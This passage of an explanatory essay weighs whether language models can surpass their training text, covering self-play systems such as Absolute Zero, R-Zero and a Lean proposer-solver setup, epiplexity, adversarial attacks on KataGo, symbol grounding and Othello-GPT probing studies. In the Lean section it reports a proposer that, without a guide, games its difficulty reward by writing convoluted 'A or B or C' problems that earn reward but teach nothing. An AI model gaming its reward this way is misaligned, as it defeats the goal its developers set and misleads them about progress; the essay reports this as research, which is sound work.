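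In science, the equivalent would be a pattern in many people's observations that none of them has noticed. Cunningham gave the hypothetical example of a model trained on centuries of astronomical records. If asked where Venus will be on June 16, the model might answer according to the theory that astronomers believed. But if given the start of an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might continue with the true position, because that is what the records would show. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model doing this.

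Text shows a model how people reason, but people's strengths and weaknesses differ from a model's. *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a LessWrong dialogue between habryka and dxu, gives the example of a model with a limited context window. Such a model would benefit from restating a long problem every few thousand tokens, before the problem drops out of the window. Human writers seldom need to do this, so the model has few examples to imitate. Pretraining also gives the model no feedback on whether its own reasoning worked.

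habryka would not be surprised if a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning fixed this particular problem. That would support the idea of cheap tuning, although researchers still dispute how much new ability reinforcement learning adds. dxu was more optimistic about what imitation can teach. AlphaZero's network learned from searches of 800 positions, yet it also improves play in much larger searches, so a skill learned on short problems can carry over to longer ones. But AlphaZero was learning from its own searches, whereas a language model sees only what writers chose to put on the page.

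A model trained on people's judgements can also do better work than those people can, because it is often easier to recognise good work than to do it. Cunningham cites a model trained on human ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 70 percent of the time, though he notes that the writers and the raters may have had different goals. This kind of training needs ratings of the model's own attempts, so it goes beyond predicting text.

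### Discovery, and people who had no internet

Go doesn't fit neatly into the last row of the table of four ways, because the rules determine the best move in every position. Someone could work out the rules from old game records and, with unlimited computing power, work out perfect play from the rules. So in principle, the human games implied AlphaZero's new strategies. In practice, nobody has extracted those strategies by training a network to predict the human games, and AlphaZero found them by playing millions of games against itself.

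By contrast, if nobody has ever given a drug to a patient, existing records may not determine whether it works, even for a reader with unlimited computing power. A good predictor could suggest which drug to try first, which might save years of work, but someone would still have to run the trial.

The sceptic on LessWrong objected more broadly that early humans had no internet to learn from, yet their descendants created everything on it. A method that has to start from the internet can't be how people produced that knowledge, so it may lack whatever ability let them do it.

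The other commenter replied that prehistoric humans went about 100,000 years without developing civilisation, perhaps because they lacked general thinking skills that a culture has to invent and pass on. Once someone had invented such a skill, others could learn it quickly. Modern text is full of these skills, so a model can start with all of them, as a modern child does, and apply them repeatedly to new problems in science and engineering without inventing many more.

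This is a reasonable answer to the objection that models have an unfair head start, since living scientists have the same one. But the history behind it is speculative, and changes in climate or population might explain the long delay just as well. Even if the history is right, people developed those skills while hunting, building and farming, where they could see whether an idea worked. A model could learn from text how to test hypotheses, but it would still need something to test them on.

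## Does self-play work outside games?

AlphaZero could test any move by playing out the game that followed. A language model practising on its own usually has no comparable way to test its outputs, so it is less clear how it would improve. A system can improve by getting new data or by using more computation to work out what its existing data implies.

In Go, the simulator and the real game are the same thing. The simulator that AlphaZero searched includes every legal position and every way the game can continue. When the program explores a new line of play, it learns a new fact about Go, just as a chemist learns a new fact from an experiment. Filming the same moves on a real board would add no information, because the physical board and stones don't affect who wins.

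MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searched using a model of the game that it had learned from play, instead of the game's rules. If a learned model is wrong, for example because it lacks a rule that rarely matters, searching further with it only repeats the mistake. MuZero could correct its model because it also played real games, where the actual rules determined what happened. Self-play can therefore work without giving the system the rules, as long as something outside the system applies them.

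Self-play is harder to apply to language than to games because language describes a world outside itself. A model can reason about a question at length and then train on its best answer, so that it reaches that answer faster next time. This is useful, and AlphaZero's network learns from its own searches in much the same way. But the model gets no new information about the world. If it is wrong about a drug's side effects, longer reasoning might reveal a conflict with something else in its training data, or might only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

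A language model can improve by training on those of its own answers that it judges best, as long as it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. This training tends to use up that advantage, because after a few rounds the model rates nearly everything it writes as good. The gains must have a limit, although it might be high.

A model could make more progress if it also worked out which questions to ask. It might build a large tree of arguments, find the uncertain claim that most of its conclusions depend on, and have a person or an experiment settle it. Most of the computation would then go into choosing which data to collect. In Go, AlphaZero's search makes this choice automatically.

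### Can computation create information?

A more radical objection is that self-play can't create information at all, and the mathematics seems to support this. In Claude Shannon's theory, information measures how unpredictable something is, and no fixed procedure can increase it. Another measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and AlphaZero's training algorithm is also short. By either measure, a trained AlphaZero network contains very little information, although it has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any human.

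*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) argues that this odd result comes from assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect chess from the rules by brute force, so AlphaZero's network would be no use to it. For an observer with limited computing power, having the algorithm is very different from having the network it produces after thousands of TPU-hours.

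Their own measure depends on how much computing the learner can afford. Consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to some data $X$ within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. For the best program, $|P|$ is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this learner can extract, and the other term is the randomness that remains.

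A secure random-number generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. By Shannon's measure, the output contains 256 bits of information, because the seed determines all of it. But a learner without the seed can't find any pattern in the output in a feasible amount of time. For that learner, the computation has created about a million bits of randomness, which isn't worth learning because it has almost no structure.

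Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to show that computation can also create structure. These are rows of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict the last row from the first.

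| Rule | Behaviour | Learnable structure | Remaining randomness | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low | Quickly learned everything |
| 30 | Chaotic | Low | High | Made no progress |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | High | Medium | Kept improving with more computing |

The three programs are almost identical and take equally long to run, but only rule 54 gave the networks much to learn. A network that can't simulate every step can still make good predictions if it learns to recognise patterns that move along the row and to predict what happens when they collide. In a related experiment, networks with enough compute did better by writing out intermediate steps, and the measured structure then fell sharply, probably because they had found the short exact rule and no longer needed the shortcuts. Go strategy may be similar, since a player who could search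 the whole game wouldn't need opening theory.

This answers the claim that self-play can't create information, but it doesn't help with facts that the rules don't imply. Let $W$ be whether a particular patient's ammonia is elevated, and let $X$ be everything a system starts with. Whatever the system computes from $X$, Shannon's theory still gives

$$I(f(X);W) \le I(X;W)$$

where $I$ is the information that one thing contains about another. If the system starts with only the rules of chess, the right-hand side is zero, and a thousand years of self-play won't improve its guess about the patient. Computation could help a language model make fuller use of what its training text says about patients, but it couldn't replace a missing blood test.

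Epiplexity also measures how much structure a learner extracts, whether or not that structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of human chess games, placing the final board position either before or after the moves. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict and gave the models more structure to learn. After further training, the board-first models were better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. The researchers also found that, for equal amounts of data, web text had more learnable structure than chess records, and small images had the least. This fits the idea that text is a good foundation for general ability, although the chess records came from human games rather than from self-play like AlphaZero's.

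### Proposers and solvers

AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength. For language models, researchers usually replace the opponent with two roles, a proposer that sets problems and a solver that tries to solve them. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems that are difficult but not impossible. As the solver gets better, the proposer has to find harder problems to keep earning its reward.

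In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one language model to both propose and solve problems, with Python as the verifier. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output. The model proposes the program and input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system then hides one of the three parts, and the model has to supply it.

For example, a program might add up the squares of a list of numbers, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 14. In a deduction problem, the solver gets the program and the input and must predict the output, 14. In an abduction problem, it gets the program and 14 and must find an input that works, so [3, 2, 1] would also be correct. In an induction problem, it must write the program from a few input-output pairs and a short description. Python then tests the solver's program on other pairs, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising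 the examples.

Training started with one example problem, a program that returns its input unchanged. The system accepted a new problem only if its program ran without errors, avoided certain risky software packages and gave the same output when run twice. No person had to write problems or answers for this stage.

Zhao and colleagues' main results come from two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The version specialised for coding rose from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics. Its overall average rose by 10.2 points to 50.4 percent, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. The gain in mathematics is impressive because the system practised only on code. But three of the models trained on human-selected mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics,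 so the overall lead depends on averaging coding and mathematics.

Like R1-Zero, these models had already been pretrained, and what they had learned made a large difference. The coding version began 3.6 points behind the ordinary one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Larger models also gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. On tests similar to the training problems, the smallest model appeared to stop improving after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points this way, compared with 4.5 from training on problems that people had collected.

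In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and Wang (2025) also removed the external verifier. They made two copies of a base model and trained one to propose questions, mostly in mathematics, and the other to solve them. The solver answered each question several times, and they treated its most common answer as correct for training.

The two systems also reward their proposers differently. If the solver makes eight attempts, the rewards before any penalties are:

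| Number of attempts | Absolute Zero, if this many are correct | R-Zero, if this many give the most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's reward is highest when the solver succeeds only once. R-Zero's is highest when half the answers agree, when a vote is not very reliable. Suppose the solver gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time and various other answers the rest of the time. The expected reward formula gives this question the highest possible score. But the wrong answer will usually win the vote, and training will then make the mistake more common.

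Even so, the method improved the models Huang and colleagues tested. *R-Zero* reports gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 points in general reasoning for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. On the project's website, they report that an 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.81 points on general tests after three rounds. The votes must have been right often enough to help. But a vote can't correct a mistake that the solver makes consistently, so these gains don't show that a system can keep improving without an outside check on its answers.

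*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) builds on R-Zero's code and shows how the solver and proposer affect each other. The solver's accuracy drops sharply whenever it gets a new set of questions, then recovers as it trains on them. An initial drop is expected when the questions get harder, but they could keep getting harder without teaching the solver anything useful.

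### When harder problems stop helping

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found this problem in longer training runs. They gave their system 3,323 mathematics problems, from school to undergraduate level, and measured how many it could eventually prove in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used. Lean checks every proof, so a popular wrong answer can't count as correct.

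They added a third role, a guide, which judges whether the proposed problems are worth practising on. All three roles started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that already had extensive reinforcement learning in Lean. Each round works as follows:

1. For each target problem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related but easier problem.
2. The solver tries each target and each new problem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
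3. The guide scores the new problems for relevance and clarity.
4. Training makes the solver's successful proofs more likely, concentrating on problems it gets right no more than half the time. It also rewards the proposer for problems that are both suitably difficult and useful in the guide's judgement.

The proposer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. The difficulty score is one minus the solver's success rate, but it is zero for problems that the solver never proves and for the easiest 30 percent of the batch. The guide's score goes up to 8, with points for relevance, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions. If the solver proves a problem in two of eight attempts and the guide gives it 6, the reward is $0.75\times6=4.5$ before rescaling. If the conclusion is too convoluted, the guide gives the problem zero, so the reward is also zero.

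After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter system had proved more of the target problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the smaller system, which had made about 6.3 million attempts in total, including those at practice problems, or roughly 1,900 per target problem. Any target it had ever proved also counted, even if it could no longer prove it.

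A better comparison is with reinforcement learning on the target problems alone. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's progress and estimated that self-play would eventually reach a solve rate 7 percent higher. Reinforcement learning had failed to solve 1,346 problems after 4 million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10 percent of these, although it took 8 million attempts. So practising on invented problems helped with some targets even though direct practice had never produced a correct solution to learn from.

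When the researchers removed the guide, the proposer began writing problems with long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". More than 80 percent of its problems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the targets, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. These problems earned the difficulty reward. The solver could prove many of them, so it had more to train on, but they didn't help it solve more targets.

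Despite this collapse, the estimated limit on the solve rate was only slightly lower without the guide (65.5 percent) than with it (67.1 percent), and the estimates themselves vary by about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to matter more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the target and the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A fixed proposer helped at first, but the solver soon learned to solve almost everything the proposer produced.

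The solver can also cause training to stall. With a different reinforcement learning method, the solver's answers quickly became less varied, until it almost always succeeded or almost always failed on a given problem. The proposer then got almost no reward and couldn't learn which problems would help. Training ended with essentially the same result as without self-play.

These results are good evidence that a model can create useful practice for itself when a reliable verifier is available. They are weaker evidence that self-play produces general ability, because Bailey and colleagues measured success on the same target problems they used in training. The researchers also relied on human judgment about what makes a good mathematical problem. During a long test run, they checked the proposer's problems for flaws and changed the guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. Self-play in Go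 doesn't need this help, because winning is the only goal.

The proposer would have to do more outside mathematics. In Lean, it only has to state a problem, because the proof checker already exists. For a robot, it would have to supply a goal, an environment and a way to measure success. Bailey and colleagues point out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they can't check their answers perfectly, so a perfect verifier may not be necessary. They also expect that the guide would eventually need to learn, because the kinds of problems that help a beginner may not help an expert.

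### Looking for problems worth learning from

Other recent work tries to reward proposers for more than the difficulty of their questions. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several versions of the solver and rewards questions that they answer differently, with a penalty for repetition. If one version is confident in a wrong answer, another version's answer might reveal the mistake. But if all the versions came from the same model, they could still make the same mistake.

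*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a related criticism of using R-Zero's reward to teach a model to use tools. The reward measures how uncertain the solver is, but not whether a tool would help it or whether solving the problem would improve its tool use. The cellular automata illustrate the general problem, since rules 30 and 54 are both hard to predict but a network can learn much more from rule 54. Ideally, a proposer would look for problems the solver can learn a lot from, but the solver's current success rate is only a rough guide to which ones those are.

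Outside mathematics and coding, a system may also need information that neither the proposer nor the solver has. *Dr. Zero* (2026) notes that earlier systems often do poorly on open-ended factual questions because they lack varied data and tools. It gives the model a search tool, so that it can use documents to write and answer questions, and reports matching or exceeding strong systems trained on human-selected questions and answers. The improvement could come from facts in the documents that the model didn't know, which means that the system is again learning from records of the world.

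*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver, which could help with tasks that have no exact checker. If the judge's standards come from pretraining, however, self-play may teach the solver to meet standards people have already written down, but it can't show that they are right.

### What self-play missed in Go and Diplomacy

Even with perfect rules, self-play can leave serious weaknesses in a program's play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which had learned through AlphaZero-style self-play. These programs won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they didn't play Go well in general. Their main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too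 late to save the stones.

The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help. Self-play may rarely have produced such positions, since neither side had learned to aim for them. This explanation is more plausible than every program making the same random mistake. The danger to the ring followed from the rules, but the programs had too little practice in situations where it mattered.

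KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The second defence repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo against it, and the third replaced KataGo's network with a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick. A wider range of training opponents might eventually make self-play robust, but these results show that a program can play far better than people and still fail to understand some positions that people understand.

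Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but usually need allies to make progress, shows a different limit of self-play. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA, without human data, to play a version in which players can't send messages. DORA reached superhuman level in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game its strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had first learned from human games.

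In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee in games where players need to cooperate. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each driver must keep left or right. A system practising with copies of itself could learn to keep left and never crash, but it would then crash every time in a country where people keep right. Neither convention is better, and the system couldn't learn from its own practice which one other drivers use.

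Bakhtin and colleagues later used human games to deal with this problem. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), they trained programs by self-play but penalised them for departing too far from a model of human play. Two of the programs entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

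## Does text say enough about the world?

The Diplomacy programs needed human games because they couldn't learn how people play by practising against copies of themselves. Text is a much larger record of what people do and see, but it contains only words. Some sceptics argue that words get their meaning from things outside language, so a system that has only words can't learn what they mean. Others object, more practically, that people never write down most of what they know about the world.

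### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad called this task difficult but not impossible, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way. They succeeded because they already had a language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. He believed that the AI programs of his day, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, were in the same position as that first-language learner.

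The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who interpret its output. Harnad proposed connecting basic words to perception. A system would learn which features of its sensory input distinguish horses from everything else, and attach the word "horse" to those features. He suggested neural networks as a way to learn them. Once the system had also learned "stripes", a sentence could teach it what a zebra is, so not every word would need its own link to perception. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses his argument to explain why text alone is ungrounded.

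*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied a similar argument to language models, claiming that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers who are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself.

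Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked about objects it had never encountered, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their retelling, the octopus is no longer expected to fail, and the castaways might never notice the switch. The question is then whether the octopus's messages mean anything apart from what the castaways read into them.

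That is a real philosophical question, but it is separate from whether a model can reach general intelligence. An octopus that gave good advice about almost anything would be very capable, whatever its words meant to it. Grounding matters for ability only if the lack of it causes failures on some tasks, and Yann LeCun thinks it does.

### LeCun's case for learning from perception

LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting. Before he left Meta, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." For example, a writer for Transformer passed her driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice, while a language model that has memorised every book about driving still can't drive a car. Driving manuals contain little about how hard to press the brake because learners find that out by pressing it.

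LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Most video generators predict pixels, so they have to deal with details that are both unpredictable and unimportant, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. A JEPA predicts a compressed description of what comes next. An encoder $E$, which is a neural network, turns the part of the video the system has seen, $x$, into a list of numbers, and does the same for the part it has to predict, $y$. A second network, $P$, tries to get from one list to the other. In simplified form, the loss is

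$$\lVert P(E(x)) - E(y)\rVert^2$$

If the leaves are unpredictable, the encoder can reduce the loss by omitting them from the description and keeping the position of the passing car. But it could also reduce the loss to zero by giving every video the same description, which would be useless, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

LeCun and his colleagues want to pair this system with another that acts and learns from the consequences. The best-known result so far is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then used about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms to teach it how actions change a scene. To move an object, the robot predicts the description that each possible action would lead to, then chooses the action whose predicted description is closest to that of a picture of the goal. According to Transformer,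 it could move objects on command that it had not seen before.

This is good evidence that a system can learn useful physical skills mostly by watching, but much weaker evidence for LeCun's larger claim, because moving a cup is very different from most intellectual tasks. His startup, AMI Labs, wants world models that can also simulate cause and effect outside the physical world, for example to break a goal like launching a product in a new market into smaller steps. Transformer notes that planning with such models is still limited to fairly short and specific tasks.

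It is also unclear whether video differs from text in kind or only in how much information it contains. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have far more information about the world than a language model, but it would still be predicting records of other people's experience without touching anything. They conclude that the two models differ only in degree. If so, LeCun is right that text leaves out a great deal, but his argument doesn't show that a system limited to text has no connection to the world.

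### How a model's states could refer to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière call their version of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem, because language models work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of explicit symbols. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding". In the first four, a word is linked to sights and movements, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a database of facts. These links all connect one representation with another, so they don't explain how representations connect to the world. The fifth, referential grounding, is the link between a representation and the thing it represents, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is the one that matters.

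The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for this link. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Text can satisfy the first condition indirectly. A causal chain connects uranium to what people have written about it, and training a model on that writing adds another link. Similarly, most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said, yet their thoughts are still about uranium.

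The second condition is needed because something can carry information without being capable of error. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without a fire isn't a mistake. Some neurons in the visual system, by contrast, evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent something if they fire when there is no edge. Pretraining selects for predicting the next token, and it isn't obvious that this task involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning. When people reward a model for true answers, training keeps the internal states that help it get facts right, so a false answer counts as a failure.

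This argument is weaker for human ratings than for checks on outcomes. A rater can reward only what looks true, so training may keep states that help a model sound convincing. If a doctor and a model share a false belief about ammonia, the doctor's rating will not reveal the error. A test suite that runs the model's code links training more firmly to the world, but only to how programs behave. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a representation doesn't have to be accurate to refer to something. This is a fair account of reference, but people who rely on a model also need it to be accurate.

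Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a camera or a body wouldn't be enough to ground a model. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, they say that a language model attached to a robot doesn't gain new powers of reference merely because another part of the system moves. They are more interested in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and actions. In these systems, training preserves some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that have the intended result.

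Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. A commenter on the blog post objected that a thermometer's reading corresponds to the temperature even though the thermometer understands nothing, and that more complicated causes wouldn't change this. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of a model's internal states can be about things in the world, not that models understand language or have minds.

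### Colours, directions and an Othello board

Researchers can more easily test how much of the world's structure a model can recover from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments by Patel and Pavlick. In one, the researchers gave GPT-3 the names of some colours with their red, green and blue values, and it did well at giving the values of other colours. In another, GPT-3 learned directions such as left and north in small grids made of text characters, and could apply them in grids the researchers had rotated. Another team compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images and found that a simple mathematical mapping could translate between their internal representations. The match improved as the models got larger.

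A matching structure doesn't prove that a model's states refer to the things they match. The four seasons and the four main compass directions both form a cycle, so they can be paired in order, but that doesn't make "spring" mean north. The experiments do undermine the claim that text contains nothing about colour or space.

The best-known test uses Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a 64-square grid and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as E3 or D6. The researchers did not tell it the rules, that there was a board, or which squares were next to each other. AlphaZero, by contrast, had the board and the rules built in.

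Othello-GPT's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It hadn't memorised the games. When Li and colleagues left all games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, out of the training data, the model still made illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time.

They then looked for the board inside the model using a probe, a smaller network that they trained to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe misread about 1.7 percent of squares. The same kind of probe misread about 26 percent when they applied it to an untrained network.

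A simpler probe, which could only take weighted sums of the network's activity, had an error rate of at least 20 percent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that it failed because it was trained to identify discs as black or white, while the model recorded whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. Suppose the model stores +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's. On Black's turn, +1 means a black disc, and on White's turn it means a white one, so no fixed weight on that number gives the colour. When the researchers trained the simple probe to identify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead, it classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers used the wrong description of what the model stores.

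In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99 percent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and found that different models had learned similar features.

### Having a map and using it

A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain information about the board, but not that the model uses it. The list of moves determines the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the position from whatever information about the moves remains in the activations. Even an untrained network preserves some of this information, which is why probes on it do better than chance.

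To find out whether the model uses its board, Li and colleagues changed it. They altered the network's internal activity until the probe reported that one disc had a different colour, then checked whether the model's predictions fitted the altered board or the original one. Nanda and colleagues did this more simply. If $x$ is the network's internal activity and $d$ is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", they replaced $x$ with

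$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The table shows the average number of mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves that the model predicted and legal moves that it missed on the altered board.

| Change to the board | Mistakes without intervention | Mistakes after intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, position possible in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
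| Li and colleagues, impossible position | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc removed | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The most convincing evidence comes from the impossible positions. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the model could not have seen them in training, yet it predicted the moves that would be legal there.

However, the model seems to use some rules of thumb alongside its accurate internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer of the network than the one where the full board became readable. They suggest that it may use a shortcut, since few squares are empty late in the game and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. But changing the internal board still changed the model's predictions in these positions, which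 suggests that it uses the board as well.

Othello is also an unusually favourable case. The moves determine the board completely, and random play produces many strange positions. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 112,000 games from human championships. It made illegal moves 5 percent of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4 percent of squares. This version had far fewer and less varied games to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

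### Good predictions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York. The models almost always predicted a legal next turn. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from those predictions was, in *Transformer*'s summary, full of nonsensical routes and impossible physics.

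Their tests compared whole sets of predictions. Two routes to the same corner should leave a driver with the same ways to continue to a given destination. If a model allows a continuation after one route but rules it out after the other, its answers don't fit any single map, even if nearly all its individual turns are legal. These mistakes have little effect on ordinary accuracy. If a left turn is legal at 99 corners out of 100, a model that always predicts it is legal will be right 99 percent of the time without tracking its location.

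The mistakes matter when something unexpected happens, such as a detour that a driver with an accurate map would handle. When Vafa and colleagues added detours about 1 percent of the time, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues tested a model of planetary motion. They trained it on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, the gravitational force between two bodies is

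$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The model's predictions didn't follow this law. The formula that fitted them best made no physical sense, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

The model didn't need Newton's law for its original task. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knows the shape of an orbit can predict where a planet will be without any idea of force. Predicting real text rewards knowledge of the world, but only as far as that knowledge improves the predictions. A model that also had to predict tides, falling objects and the paths of spacecraft would benefit more from learning one law that covers them all. This favors broad training data, which language models have, but such data doesn't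 guarantee that they will learn the law.

The orbit study also counts against the view that perception would fix text's shortcomings. The model learned from positions rather than people's descriptions of them, and still missed the law. Video generators have a similar weakness. World Labs, which builds them, wrote that the output of its own model and Google's Genie 3 is limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is". Transformer reports that a generated city can look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through it. LeCun could fairly reply that these systems predict pixels, which is the approach he rejects. But a JEPA also learns by prediction, so researchers would need to test it with detours and unfamiliar forces too.

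The Othello and New York results are compatible. The Othello interventions show that a model can build an internal map from records alone and use it, but the New York tests show that accurate predictions are not enough to prove that a model has done so. Finding out whether it has done so for a particular subject requires testing it in situations where a good map and a collection of shortcuts would give different answers.

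### AlphaZero's grounding

AlphaZero easily passes Coelho Mollo and Millière's test. Its network receives the actual position, so its internal states carry information about the pieces. Training keeps those states because they help predict good moves and the winner, and the result of the game shows when a forecast was wrong. No human has to interpret the states to connect them to the pieces. A chess bishop is just a piece that moves diagonally, so AlphaZero isn't missing any information about it.

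But AlphaZero's states refer to nothing outside the game, so it can't be wrong about anything else. In a language model's training text, the word "bishop" can mean a member of the clergy as well as a chess piece, and the text connects the clergy with cathedrals, politics and history. The model may be wrong about any of these, and its link to them depends on what people saw and wrote.

| System | What its states can be about | What connects them |
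| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | One game | The rules and the results of its own games |
| Othello-GPT | One game | Records of legal moves |
| Base language model | Almost anything people write about | The causal history of the text |
| Fine-tuned language model | Almost anything people write about | The same history, plus ratings and automatic checks |
| Robot model trained on actions | Objects and movements in its training | Sensor readings and the results of actions |

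Grounding and breadth are therefore separate properties. Self-play is very well grounded because the rules of the game define everything the system needs to know, but extending it to medicine would require a simulation that behaves as real patients do. A language model starts with a lot of information about patients, but its developers have to find out which parts are correct.

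## How much each method learns from an example

A child learns to talk after hearing at most about a hundred million words, while the leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Sceptics conclude that the models learn inefficiently, however much information about the world their training text contains. If they are right, this counts heavily against the models under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which depends on how efficiently a system learns.

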